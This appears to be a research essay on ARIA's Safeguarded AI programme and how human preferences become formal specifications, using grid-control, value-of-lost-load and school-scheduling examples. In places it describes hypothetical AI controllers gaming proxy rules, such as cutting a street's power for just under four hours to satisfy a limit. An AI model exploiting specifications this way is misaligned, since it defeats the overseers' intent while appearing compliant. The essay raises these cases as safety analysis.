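Since May, ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It is also accepting applications on a rolling basis from teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce. In its list of funding opportunities, ARIA gives the budget as £20 million and expects to fund three to six teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

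The table places the programme's components in the four-place scheme, before and after the pivot.

| Component | Place | 2024 thesis | Since the pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that helps experts write world models | Drafter | A frontier model adapted by the programme | Frontier models from outside, using the programme's tools |
| AI that helps people state goals and limits | Drafter | The same adapted model, with special interfaces | Frontier models from outside, with special interfaces |
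| Description of the system and its surroundings | World model | Power grids, supply chains, epidemics and similar systems | Software and hardware first, physical systems later |
| Limits agreed by stakeholders | Specification | Bounds on the probability of harm | Security properties first, with continuing research on how groups can agree on risks |
| Proof search | Solver | A second adapted frontier model | Frontier models from outside |
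| Production of the controller or code | Solver | A third adapted frontier model | AI agents that write code along with its proof |
| Proof checker | None (it is the verifier) | A small trusted program | A small trusted program, redesigned for many agents at once |
| Decision to deploy | None (people are the approvers) | Stakeholders, through a formal process | Organisations and regulators that rely on the proofs |

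The main change is who trains the drafter and the solver. Under the 2024 thesis, an institution funded by ARIA would have adapted both, and ARIA could have set conditions on what they learned. Outside companies now train them and decide what they learn, and the same model may fill both roles.

### Whether the programme aims to avoid human models

Describing Safeguarded AI as a way of keeping human models out of the solver is an interpretation. Neither thesis gives avoiding human models as an aim, nor do the 2022 post, the interview about the pivot or ARIA's current pages. The 2022 architecture supports this interpretation best, because its solver would have received people's wishes only as finished requirements. The 2024 thesis supports it much less, because its solver is an adapted frontier model.

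Dalrymple wanted to limit how much the system would have to learn about human values. In his comments on the 2022 post, he proposed finding out what people want mainly through conversation, instead of having an AI infer their values from behaviour. He believed that getting through the current period safely would not require very many human values, a view related to his "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" that a set of understandable limits could make catastrophe unlikely. He does not argue that information about human values could itself be dangerous, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's concern.

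He also presented the architecture as a compromise forced by lack of time. He would have preferred AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but feared that nobody would build it before AI became too powerful. He thought something like more ambitious value learning would be necessary in the long run. Garrabrant also expected human values to come in later, but his reason for waiting was that an AI that reasons about people is difficult to oversee.

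The programme's choice of applications has kept it away from some subjects that involve a lot of human behaviour, though again for other reasons. The 2024 thesis favours problems that scientists already understand and can predict, and warns that models of crime or social outcomes may contain biases that are hard to notice. Yet its list of possible applications includes epidemics, business processes and robots that work among people. Cybersecurity usually requires less knowledge of people than any of these. A proof about a firewall can assume an attacker may send any message, without predicting which messages a real person would send. ARIA chose cybersecurity because attacks were becoming more urgent and results in information technology come quickly.

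## How have control engineering and operations research separated human goals from machine optimisation?

Dalrymple's idea of giving the solver only finished requirements has precedents dating back to the mid-twentieth century. Control engineering designs systems that steer machines, and operations research uses mathematics to plan things like transport and production. In both fields, people choose an objective and constraints, and an algorithm finds the solution that scores best. The algorithm needs no other information about what people want.

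### A regulator with one number to adjust

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard controller for keeping something close to a target. Murray (2006), in *LQR Control*, applies it to the speed of a car and the sideways position of a simplified aircraft. The smallest version has a single variable. Let x(k) be how far the grid's frequency is from 50 Hz at step k, in millihertz (thousandths of a hertz), and let u(k) be the controller's correction. The world model is one line:

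x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

The controller minimises the sum, over all future steps, of

q x² + r u²

Here q is the penalty on deviation and r is the penalty on effort. Squaring penalises one large deviation more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Suppose the lowest possible total cost starting from a deviation x is Px², for some number P. The best correction u minimises q x² + r u² + P(x + u)², which is the cost of this step plus the lowest possible cost of all later steps. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, where the gain K is P/(r + P). Substituting this back gives P² = qP + qr. With q = r = 1, P is 1.618 and K is 0.618, so the controller removes 61.8% of the deviation at each step. Raising r to 10 reduces K to 0.270.

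The table shows what happens when the frequency starts 100 millihertz too low and q = 1.

| | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain K | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.270 |
| First correction (millihertz) | 61.8 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Deviation left after one step | 38.2 | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Deviation left after five steps | 0.8 | 8.4 | 20.7 |

Suppose an engineer wants the deviation to be below 10 millihertz after five steps, with no correction above 50 millihertz because larger ones wear out the equipment. The engineer first tries r = 1, but the first correction is too large, and then r = 10, but the recovery is too slow. Setting r = 4 meets both requirements. The algorithm receives only the new value of r, not the engineer's concern about wear.

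Hespanha's *Linear Systems* mentions Bryson's rule, a simple way to choose the first values, which sets each penalty to 1 divided by the square of the largest acceptable value. If the engineer will accept deviations of up to 100 millihertz and corrections of up to 50, then q is 1/10,000 and r is 1/2,500. Only the ratio between q and r affects the gain, so these values give the same controller as q = 1 and r = 4.

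Larger problems usually take more attempts. In *Modern Control Design*, Tewari (2002) designs a regulator for a flexible bomber aircraft that must settle within five seconds of a disturbance without exceeding set limits on acceleration, pitch rate and control-surface movement. He finds suitable penalties "after some trial and error". His requirements are the settling time and the limits, and the quadratic cost is a convenient way to meet them. Lecturers at the Technion in Israel teach that no single cost function can reflect every requirement, so engineers should treat optimisation as a design tool and not as the goal itself.

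This repeated adjustment is a mild form of outer-loop optimisation. But adjusting only one number leaves little room for a hidden flaw, so the engineer's approval is still good evidence about the controller.

### Putting a price on a power cut

An engineer can judge a frequency curve by eye, but some objectives require a figure for what other people would tolerate. Suppose a small grid needs 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Its cheap plants can supply 95 MW at £80 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A standby generator can supply the remaining 5 MW, but at £12,000 per MWh, mostly because of the cost of starting it for a single hour. The alternative is to disconnect some customers. If g₁ is the cheap supply, g₂ the standby supply and s the demand left unserved, the solver must

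minimise 80g₁ + 12,000g₂ + Vs, subject to g₁ + g₂ + s = 100, g₁ ≤ 95 and g₂ ≤ 5, with none of the three below zero.

V is the value of lost load, the cost that planners assign to each MWh that customers want but don't receive. Suppose the shortfall is 5 MWh. If V is £10,000, disconnecting customers costs £50,000 and running the generator costs £60,000, so the solver disconnects them. If V is £23,271, disconnecting them costs £116,355, so the solver runs the generator. The decision changes when V reaches £12,000. The solver uses V only as a coefficient, and would do the same arithmetic if V were the price of coal.

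The figure of £23,271 comes from *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* by NERA, an economics consultancy. NERA used a stated-preference survey, which asked British customers about hypothetical power cuts of different lengths with different payments attached. Economists use the answers to estimate the smallest payment that customers would accept in return for a power cut, then divide it by the electricity that the customers would have used. If a household would accept £10 for a cut during which it would have used half a kilowatt-hour, its value of lost load is £20 per kilowatt-hour, or £20,000 per MWh.

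The new figure is within about 1% of the one most commonly used in Britain, which comes from a 2011 study and is worth £23,575 in 2025 prices. Both numbers in the division have fallen since then. Customers would now accept less money for a short power cut, perhaps because more of their devices have batteries or because power cuts have become rarer. They also use less electricity, which cancels out most of the difference.

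A single figure can also mislead in other ways. NERA found that customers value avoiding a power cut more in winter than in summer, but the value per MWh is lower in winter. Suppose a household would want £10 for a summer cut in which it loses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and £12 for a winter cut in which it loses 0.6. The value is then £25,000 per MWh in summer and £20,000 in winter. A planner who compared only the values per MWh might conclude that winter power cuts matter less. NERA asks whether it is time to stop reporting the value per MWh.

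Electricity North West's *VoLL 2 Customer Survey (Multiplier Effect) Key Findings Report* (2020) criticises the uniform value for assuming that a power cut affects all customers equally. With the same V for every customer, the solver gives a home with medical equipment no priority over a warehouse when choosing which to disconnect. The company's *Methodology for Estimating the Costs of Long Duration Supply Interruptions* (2025) proposes adding ten kinds of household cost for long power cuts, because the standard value omits some of the harm these cuts cause.

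Like the 1-in-30 limit, V is a human model far too simple for a solver to use to manipulate people. But that simplicity also removes the differences between customers, so planners who want fairer decisions have to put some of that information back.

### Choosing weights for several goals

Many public decisions involve goals that have no agreed price. Decision analysts often use a method called swing weighting to compare them. They describe the worst and best realistic outcomes for each goal, then ask the decision makers which improvement from worst to best would be most valuable. The decision makers give that improvement 100 points and score the others relative to it.

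Suppose a school district wants to choose new start times. Its officials give 100 points to letting nearly all teenagers start later, 60 to saving $12 million on buses and 40 to leaving every family's schedule unchanged. A sweeping plan fully achieves the first two goals and none of the third, so it scores 160. A modest plan achieves 60% of the first, 40% of the second and 70% of the third, so it loses with 60 + 24 + 28 = 112. If parents would give 200 points to unchanged schedules, the modest plan wins by 224 to 160.

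The questions have to refer to definite ranges, because whether money matters more than sleep depends on how much of each is at stake. If the possible savings fell from $12 million to $1 million, the officials should give them far fewer than 60 points.

Surveys can supply such weights on a larger scale. In *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025), researchers worked with a school district on a rezoning that affected more than 50,000 students. Community members and policymakers helped decide which goals the algorithm would optimise, and surveys helped set the weights.

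But people may not know their weights until they see what is possible. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation*, the abstract of a talk on school zoning, points out that planners usually ask for preferences before showing anyone a feasible map. In multi-objective optimisation, the solver instead produces a range of plans that are Pareto-optimal across the goals, and people choose among them. They never have to state a weight, although each choice implies something about the weights they would give.

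### Boston's school start times

Boston tested this division of labour in 2017. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) describes how the school district held a national competition to improve its bus routes, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. The team's algorithm assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and assigned buses to the routes. It helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7% that summer.

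The district then asked for new start times. Start times affect transport costs because a bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. Three schools that each need ten buses require 30 in total if they all start at 8:30, but perhaps only ten if they start an hour apart. The district also wanted older students to start later, younger ones to finish earlier, and the most medically fragile students to have priority.

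The algorithm did very well on these goals. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the proposed schedule would have saved an additional $12 million a year. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. But 85% of schools would have had new start times, with a median change of one hour.

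The Boston School Committee approved the policy unanimously, and many parents were furious. According to Metro's *Boston Public Schools Will Not Implement New School Start Times*, many families faced a start two hours earlier. An earlier finish also meant paying for more after-school care. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan partly on grounds of racial equity. He said at one meeting that 10% of white students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black students and 27% of Latino students, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Metro also reported that the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups thought the changes would disproportionately harm families of color.

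Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December 2017. He wrote in a letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the new times would have achieved the district's academic goals but disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended. The policy aims he listed did not include keeping times close to what families were used to.

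The algorithm had no information about how parents would react, so their protest was a fairly independent check on its output, and it revealed the problem before any child's school day changed. But the protest came very late, and the district gave up the benefits of the change as well as avoiding the disruption. Some families had wanted the change, including those at schools that finished after 4:10.

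Two members of the Boston team tried a different approach in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, describes a faster algorithm that let officials explore many schedules themselves. Delarue explains in UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* that the researchers stopped looking for the best schedule and settled for ones that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget. A simpler estimate of transport costs cut the calculation from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. Officials ticked boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints, then looked at the results. One constraint they added aligned afternoon finishing times at nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together.

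San Francisco changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021, a larger share than Boston had proposed, and saved more than $5 million a year. A survey the following year suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain Boston's failure. An essay in The Regulatory Review also blames how poorly the plan was explained to Bostonians. But San Francisco was also helped by a new California law that required later starts for older students, and by the pandemic, which had moved classes online and already disrupted families' routines. The comparison supports letting officials explore the options, but it can't show how much doing so contributed to San Francisco's success.

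In both cities, people had to supply the knowledge of what families would accept. San Francisco's officials could apply that knowledge while the schedule was still easy to change, and the solver received it only as constraints.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Another way to obtain an objective is to watch what people do. Inverse optimal control starts with a person's behaviour and calculates which objective would make that behaviour optimal. For the one-variable regulator, the equations above can be rearranged to give

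r/q = (1 − K)/K²

If a human operator corrects half of the deviation at each step, K is 0.5 and the ratio is 2. The operator appears to care twice as much about effort as about deviation, and a designer could build the same penalties into a machine's objective.

The calculation assumes that the operator understands the grid. Suppose the operator wrongly believes that every correction has twice its real effect. When they correct half the deviation, they think they are removing all of it. Removing all of it is the best choice only for someone who doesn't mind effort at all, so the same behaviour now implies r = 0. To choose between these explanations, the designer needs a human model that describes what the operator believes as well as what they do. Mistakes in that model become mistakes in the objective, and the designer may not be able to detect them from the data because, as the Technion's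 lecturers point out, every controller is optimal for some cost function.

In Britain, for example, regulations from 2014 set the Reliability Standard at an expected three hours a year in which electricity supply falls short of demand. The government's Panel of Technical Experts (2025) observed that NESO and the responsible minister had in practice aimed for much greater security, and called this their "revealed preferences". The panel has no authority to say what the standard should be, so it checked whether NESO's latest recommendations were consistent with the targets NESO actually recommends.

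Such a choice implies a value of lost load. Suppose that keeping one more megawatt of capacity available costs £60,000 a year. If officials stop buying when three hours of expected shortage a year remain, another megawatt would save 3 MWh a year, which implies a value of £20,000 per MWh. If they continue until only one hour remains, the implied value is £60,000 per MWh. An observer can't tell from the purchases alone whether officials believe that customers value reliability this highly, distrust the forecasts, or expect more blame for a blackout than for higher bills.

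The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) later suggested that the government consider whether to align the standard with the risk appetite evident in its targets. That would turn an inference from officials' behaviour into a written specification, but only after people had reviewed the inference.

### Weak solvers and narrow problems

These examples weaken the objection that a system without human models can't be useful. The San Francisco algorithm had no model of what a parent wants and still saved millions of dollars. But people had already reduced the problem to bus costs, start times and a list of constraints. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this kind of reduction one of the main difficulties for more ambitious tasks.

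It also helps that the world models were small. For the one-variable regulator, an engineer can calculate exactly how wrong the model can be before the regulator fails to return the frequency to 50 Hz. If each correction has b times its expected effect, the deviation is multiplied by 1 − bK at each step, so the frequency returns to 50 Hz as long as bK is between 0 and 2. The real effect can therefore be up to 3.2 times the predicted effect when K = 0.618, and up to 7.4 times when K = 0.270. Nobody can make such a simple calculation for a model that covers an epidemic, a power grid and the people who depend on both.

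Boston's algorithm was a weak solver by the standards of guaranteed-safe AI, yet it found a plan that met the stated goals but sacrificed something families cared about. A stronger solver with a larger model would have more opportunities to do the same. Boston's parents could also understand the part of the plan that affected them, a single time of day. They would have had much more trouble understanding a neural network that controlled the buses from minute to minute.

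Finally, researchers wrote these algorithms for particular tasks and included only what they chose to put in, so keeping out knowledge of people took no effort. It would take effort with a solver adapted from a frontier model.

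## How do people's preferences become a formal specification?

In classical control, an engineer can express a preference by changing one weight. A guaranteed-safe specification needs more detail, because a proof covers only what is in the specification. Suppose people want a grid controller that never puts anyone in danger. Before a solver can use this preference, somebody has to define danger in terms of the world model, choose how much risk to allow and settle disagreements about both. Much of this work has to be repeated whenever someone finds an unacceptable plan that meets the specification.

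### Putting a wish into the world model's terms

Dalrymple's 2022 architecture included an agenda-setting system to help stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes were negotiable. On the grid, they might negotiate over how often power cuts happen but not over whether hospitals keep their supply. Ammann also wants tools that help people state goals when their knowledge is tacit, incomplete or spread among several parties. For example, an engineer may know that a certain substation fails in wet weather but never have written it down.

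A term such as "in danger" then needs a variable in the world model. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the example "Injured", which is true or false in each state of the model. For the grid, engineers might count a person as injured if their home loses power for more than four hours in freezing weather. NESO's single-bus model could not express this condition, because it contains no homes. The world model must therefore be detailed enough to represent what people want to protect.

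The four-hour rule is only a proxy for injury. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A controller bound by the four-hour rule could cut a street's power for 3 hours and 55 minutes, restore it for five minutes and cut it again. A stronger solver therefore needs a more accurate definition.

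Some definitions are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a self-driving car to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision. Similarly, the grid's specification does not need to define a good demand forecast if it can define a power cut.

### A limit on the harm an AI causes

Both versions of ARIA's thesis give the same example of a specification. It is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. One way to write it is

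max over P in M of P(for some person i, Hᵢ(π, U) = 1 and Hᵢ(0, U) = 0) ≤ p

Here U is everything that cannot be known in advance, such as the weather and equipment faults. Hᵢ(π, U) is 1 if person i comes to harm when the controller follows policy π, and 0 otherwise. Hᵢ(0, U) is defined the same way for a world in which the AI does nothing. M is the set of probability distributions that the world model allows, so the limit p must hold even for the worst of them.

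In a hypothetical example, a home has a breathing machine whose battery lasts four hours. "Doing nothing" means leaving the grid to its existing control room, and a simulator runs 10,000 possible years under both arrangements.

| | Long power cut with the AI | No long power cut with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long power cut without the AI | 180 years | 120 years |
| No long power cut without the AI | 20 years | 9,680 years |

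The AI reduces the home's annual risk from 3% to 2%. But in 20 of the simulated years it causes a long cut that the control room would have avoided, so the formula gives 0.2%. If p is 0.1%, the AI fails, although it prevents six times as many long cuts as it causes. This result fits the common moral view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who cares only about the total number of power cuts would call that result a mistake.

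The two totals are not enough to evaluate the formula. If the risks are 3% and 2%, the probability of a new harm could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, depending on how much the bad years overlap. The world model therefore has to simulate both arrangements under the same weather and faults.

The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the AI stopped sending commands, generators would hold their last settings and the grid would probably fail. Against that baseline, almost any harm would have happened anyway, so almost any controller would pass. The existing control room is a better baseline, but its staff may lose their skills after ten years of relying on the AI. A specification that kept comparing the AI with the control room as it is at the time would then slowly become easier to meet.

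People also have to decide whether the limit applies to each person or to the whole population. If a million homes each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the probability that at least one is harmed is about 63%.

### What counts as harm

In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, summarise it as a starting point for safety specifications. The definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that calculate each one from its causes. To find what would have happened otherwise, the user changes one variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it.

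The definition of harm gives every outcome o a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility d, the level that is normal in the circumstances. An event that leads to outcome o causes harm if u(o) is less than d and some alternative event would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

Suppose the grid's frequency is falling and the controller has three options. For one household, doing nothing leads to a day-long blackout, with a utility of 0.1. Disconnecting its street for an hour gives 0.7, and discharging a large battery gives 1. The controller disconnects the street. Under ARIA's formula, this does not harm the household, because it would have lost power for longer if the controller had done nothing. Under Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition, with a default utility of 0.9, the disconnection is a harm, because 0.7 is below 0.9 and discharging the battery would have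 prevented it. Their definition compares the action with every alternative in the model, not only with doing nothing.

One objection is that the choice of default utility settles much of the moral question of what counts as harm. If the default were 0.6, the same power cut would not count as harm. In a region where the power fails every day, the normal level might well be that low, and a controller could keep the service poor indefinitely without harming anyone by this definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the default depends on context, and in their summary they treat it as a given part of the model.

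Removing the default would create a different problem, because any failure to provide the best possible outcome would then count as harm, even not sending every household free electricity. Somebody has to decide what people are entitled to expect, and the definition leaves room for that decision without specifying a method for making it.

### How complete a specification needs to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of creating a specification from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The grid examples here are illustrations.

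| Level | Specification | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Engineers deploy the controller without stating a requirement |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate safety by intuition | A panel watches simulations and votes |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Keep everyone safe", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | The 1-in-30 limit on falls to 48.8 Hz |
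| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | A limit on harm, with a network judging who has come to harm |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Definitions of injury and hardship, each checked by experts |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of the ways the controller could endanger people |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people want, in every context | The same, plus what each customer would give up for reliable power |

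Higher levels do not always require more knowledge about people. A level 2 specification relies on everything a language model has learned about what people mean by "safe", while a level 3 specification may contain only a single fraction. Level 7 would require the richest human model. ARIA's harm formula could belong to level 4, 5 or 6, depending on how its users define "Injured".

At every level, a specification must be bounded, meaning it has a highest possible degree of satisfaction. Dalrymple and colleagues require a system to satisfy its specification completely, which would be impossible without such a limit. For example, a controller that earned a point for every megawatt-hour it delivered would have an unbounded objective, because it could always score higher by building more power stations.

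A bounded objective gives a controller a reason to stop optimising only if people also set a level that is good enough. Suppose the annual blackout risk is 10% with no reserve power, and each extra unit of reserve halves it. Two units reduce the risk to 2.5%, which meets a limit of 1 in 30. A controller that instead maximised the probability of avoiding a blackout would add a third unit, then a fourth, because that probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

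Stopping early also has a drawback, because the specification doesn't rank plans that meet the limit, even if people would like one better than another. Anything else people care about has to be written as another requirement.

### Whether a few limits could be enough

Dalrymple thinks early systems need only the short list of limits in his deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions), not a level 7 specification. In his 2022 post, each limit is a feature that people can understand and that scores every possible future at 0 or less. The hypothesis is that humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe if all the scores are close to 0, and that achievable technology can keep them close to 0. For a fixed period after deployment, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count, much as in the harm formula.

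He argues for this partly from history, because he thinks increasingly precise laws about what is definitely bad have done much to reduce bad things. His limits would also guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. He acknowledges that people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines, but he takes hope from Google's billions of lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. But programmers also find mistakes by running their code, and nobody could safely discover a missing limit that way if the result would be an existential catastrophe.

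To find suitable limits, Dalrymple looked to work by Garrabrant and another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, on boundaries between agents. A boundary separates the inside of something, such as a body or a household, from everything outside it. One mathematical tool for describing boundaries is the Markov blanket. If I is the state of the inside, O the outside and B the boundary, then B is a Markov blanket when

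P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B)

Once an observer knows the state of the boundary, the outside gives no further information about the inside. For a house, the boundary might include its walls, doors and cables. A specification could forbid an AI from forcing its way through them, and it would not need to describe what the people inside value. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes Dalrymple as suggesting that a world with powerful AIs may need a "night watchman" able to threaten force, but that perhaps the watchman should only defend such boundaries, including those of aggressors.

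This approach deliberately leaves out a good deal. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple expects it to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. Cancer develops inside the body, where treatment would itself cross the boundary.

A grid controller can also do harm without crossing a boundary. Suppose it disconnects one district on a freezing night to keep the rest of the country supplied, and an elderly resident dies of cold. A rule against crossing boundaries would allow this, because the controller only stopped sending electricity and nothing entered the resident's home. ARIA's formula would count the death if the existing control room would have kept the district connected. Dalrymple's minimum standard of living might also rule out the disconnection, but only if someone specified how much heating a person needs, and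 boundaries were supposed to make that kind of knowledge about people unnecessary.

The hypothesis concerns only existential catastrophe, so one death does not refute it. But an AI could cause a catastrophe in a similar way, by buying up land and energy through voluntary trades until many people could no longer afford food. The minimum standard of living therefore seems essential to the hypothesis.

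In an online comment, William D'Alessandro recommended that supporters of boundaries study what philosophers have written about non-interference and non-domination. Non-domination means that nobody has unchecked power over you, even power they never use. A controller that could cut off any household at will would violate this principle without crossing a boundary. Another commenter doubted that any finite list of rules could ensure existential safety. The claim that such a list exists remains a conjecture, and the gaps in the boundary approach suggest that it would need more than "do not cross boundaries".

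### Setting limits when people disagree

A single limit may be too crude for accidents of very different sizes. In its 2024 call for research on these questions, ARIA expressed interest in societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use. Such a curve shows, for each number N, how often accidents kill at least N people. A version for the grid could allow a million customers to be disconnected once in 30 years, but ten million only once in 1,000 years. A controller with rare but enormous failures might satisfy the first limit and break the second.

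ARIA offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months, starting in March 2025, and funded six teams. One of them, led by Markus Brill, studies how to combine people's safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The team's work has led to rules for deciding which options a society should consent to. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) analyses and tests these rules. One use it mentions is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval.

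In Dong and colleagues' model, each person scores every option and also reports which ones they find acceptable. The result can be any set of options, including none or all of them. They want to exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better option exists.

One of their rules, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, combines majority support with protection for minorities. A group of people who all disapprove of an option can block it if

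g/s > 1 − b

where g is the size of the group, s is the number of people who approve of the option, and b is the share of all options that every member of the group prefers to it.

Suppose 100 representatives consider ten rules for choosing whom to disconnect in an emergency. Seventy approve of a rule that always disconnects rural areas first. The other 30 live in rural areas, disapprove of the rule, and all prefer the same six alternatives to it. Here g/s is 30/70, or 0.43, which is greater than 1 − b, or 0.4, so the 30 can block a rule that would easily have won a majority vote. If they agreed on only five better alternatives, 1 − b would be 0.5 and they could not block it. A group of ten could block an option that the other 90 approved only if all ten ranked it last.

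Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including rankings of AI answers to ethical questions and opinions about who should receive a donated kidney. Majority approval accepted an option that violated their measure of minority protection in 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 about kidneys. In all 60 kidney cases, a rule designed only to protect minorities accepted an option that fewer than half of the people approved of. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both failures in every dataset, as their theorems guarantee. It often accepted options that some people rejected even when everyone approved of another option, but an additional filter removes these.

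The method is not yet ready to be used for writing a grid's specification. None of the five datasets covers infrastructure risks, and the analysis assumes that people report their views honestly, although a minority could gain by exaggerating its objections. Risk limits can also take any value within a range, and calculating the full set of acceptable options in such cases is an open problem.

Developers also combine people's views, less visibly, when they train a language model on human feedback. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) analyses two training methods as voting systems. (Wesley Holliday is a member of Brill's team.) With Nash Learning from Human Feedback, an answer can become less likely after gaining support if the setting that keeps the model close to its original behaviour is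 too weak. The result can also depend on the order in which batches of feedback arrive. Direct Preference Optimization avoids both problems but breaks two other principles about how the result should change when more people vote. The analysis covers language models, not formal specifications, but if a level 4 specification used a neural network trained in one of these ways to judge harm, it would contain a voting system that its approvers might never have examined.

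Another ARIA project, led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, aims to encourage research on better formal models of society. The institute's main proposal is in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 position paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They argue that neither utility functions nor written prompts represent values adequately, partly because both struggle with manipulation and changing values. They propose "thick models of value", which have more structure, and discuss five uses, including negotiation and democratic regulation. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the institute imagines AI representatives that negotiate using a deep understanding of their constituents' core values. Such representatives would need far richer human models than Dalrymple's short list of limits.

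ARIA also funds Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation to work on specifications that people reach through deliberation. ARIA's project list includes no results from this work.

### Revising a specification after counterexamples

Agreement on a specification does not show that it is right. The 1-in-30 limit applies to falls in frequency, so a controller could meet it by disconnecting customers whenever the frequency got close to 48.8 Hz, leaving more people without power. Each correction to the specification adds some information about people, but may still leave something out. If engineers limited the number of customers disconnected, the controller could disconnect the same district every time. A limit for each household would prevent that, but it would treat a home with a breathing machine like any other.

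Dalrymple's 2022 plan included software to track such changes, like the systems programmers use to manage versions of code. People would also have to update the specification whenever the world model changed. For example, if engineers replaced the single national frequency with one for each region, they would have to decide whether the limit applied to the average or to every region.

A search for counterexamples, like testing, cannot show that no mistakes remain. Even with a valid proof, people's confidence that the specification expresses what they want depends on the cases they have thought of or that an AI has chosen to show them.

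### How much the finished specification says about people

Combining people's views removes most of the information about individuals. In the example with 100 representatives and ten rules, recording one person's ranking of the rules and the point below which rules are unacceptable takes about 25 bits. All 100 responses take about 2,500 bits, while the final list of permitted rules takes only ten, one for each rule. A solver given this list could determine which rules people had rejected, but not who had objected or why.

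Other specifications contain much more information about people. A limit for each household could include a list of homes with medical equipment, which would give the solver the locations where a power cut would do the most damage. A neural network used to assess harm could contain still more, in a form that the people approving it could not easily inspect.

ARIA's harm formula is short, but evaluating it takes a lot of knowledge about people. The world model has to predict, both with the AI and without it, who would be at home during a winter power cut, how long they could stand the cold and whether they would go to a neighbour's house.

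## How are people represented inside a formal world model?

A limit on harm concerns what happens to people, so the world model usually has to describe how people behave around the system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be necessary in many cases. They doubt that anyone can create a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their solution is to represent people nondeterministically, giving each person a set of possible behaviours with no likelihoods attached.

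A set of possible behaviours can be easy to understand because it includes so little psychology. Any engineer can read and question the assumption that "a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment". Assigning probabilities requires more knowledge, and sometimes there is no sensible way to do it, which is Dalrymple's main reason for including nondeterminism in his programme's modelling language. For example, nobody can list every way a driver might misread an unfamiliar road sign, let alone say how often each one happens.

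### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The driving examples here are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A car that imitates recorded human driving |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A neural network that generates realistic street scenes |
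| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against models from science | A learned account of when people cross, compared with published traffic research |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which experts audit in full | The same account, after specialists have checked every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics | Equations for tyres and brakes |
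| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that the software never orders braking and acceleration together |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 uses a world model. Safety at level 0 depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, while safety at level 5 depends on no assumptions about the world, which is feasible only for narrow requirements such as the one in the table.

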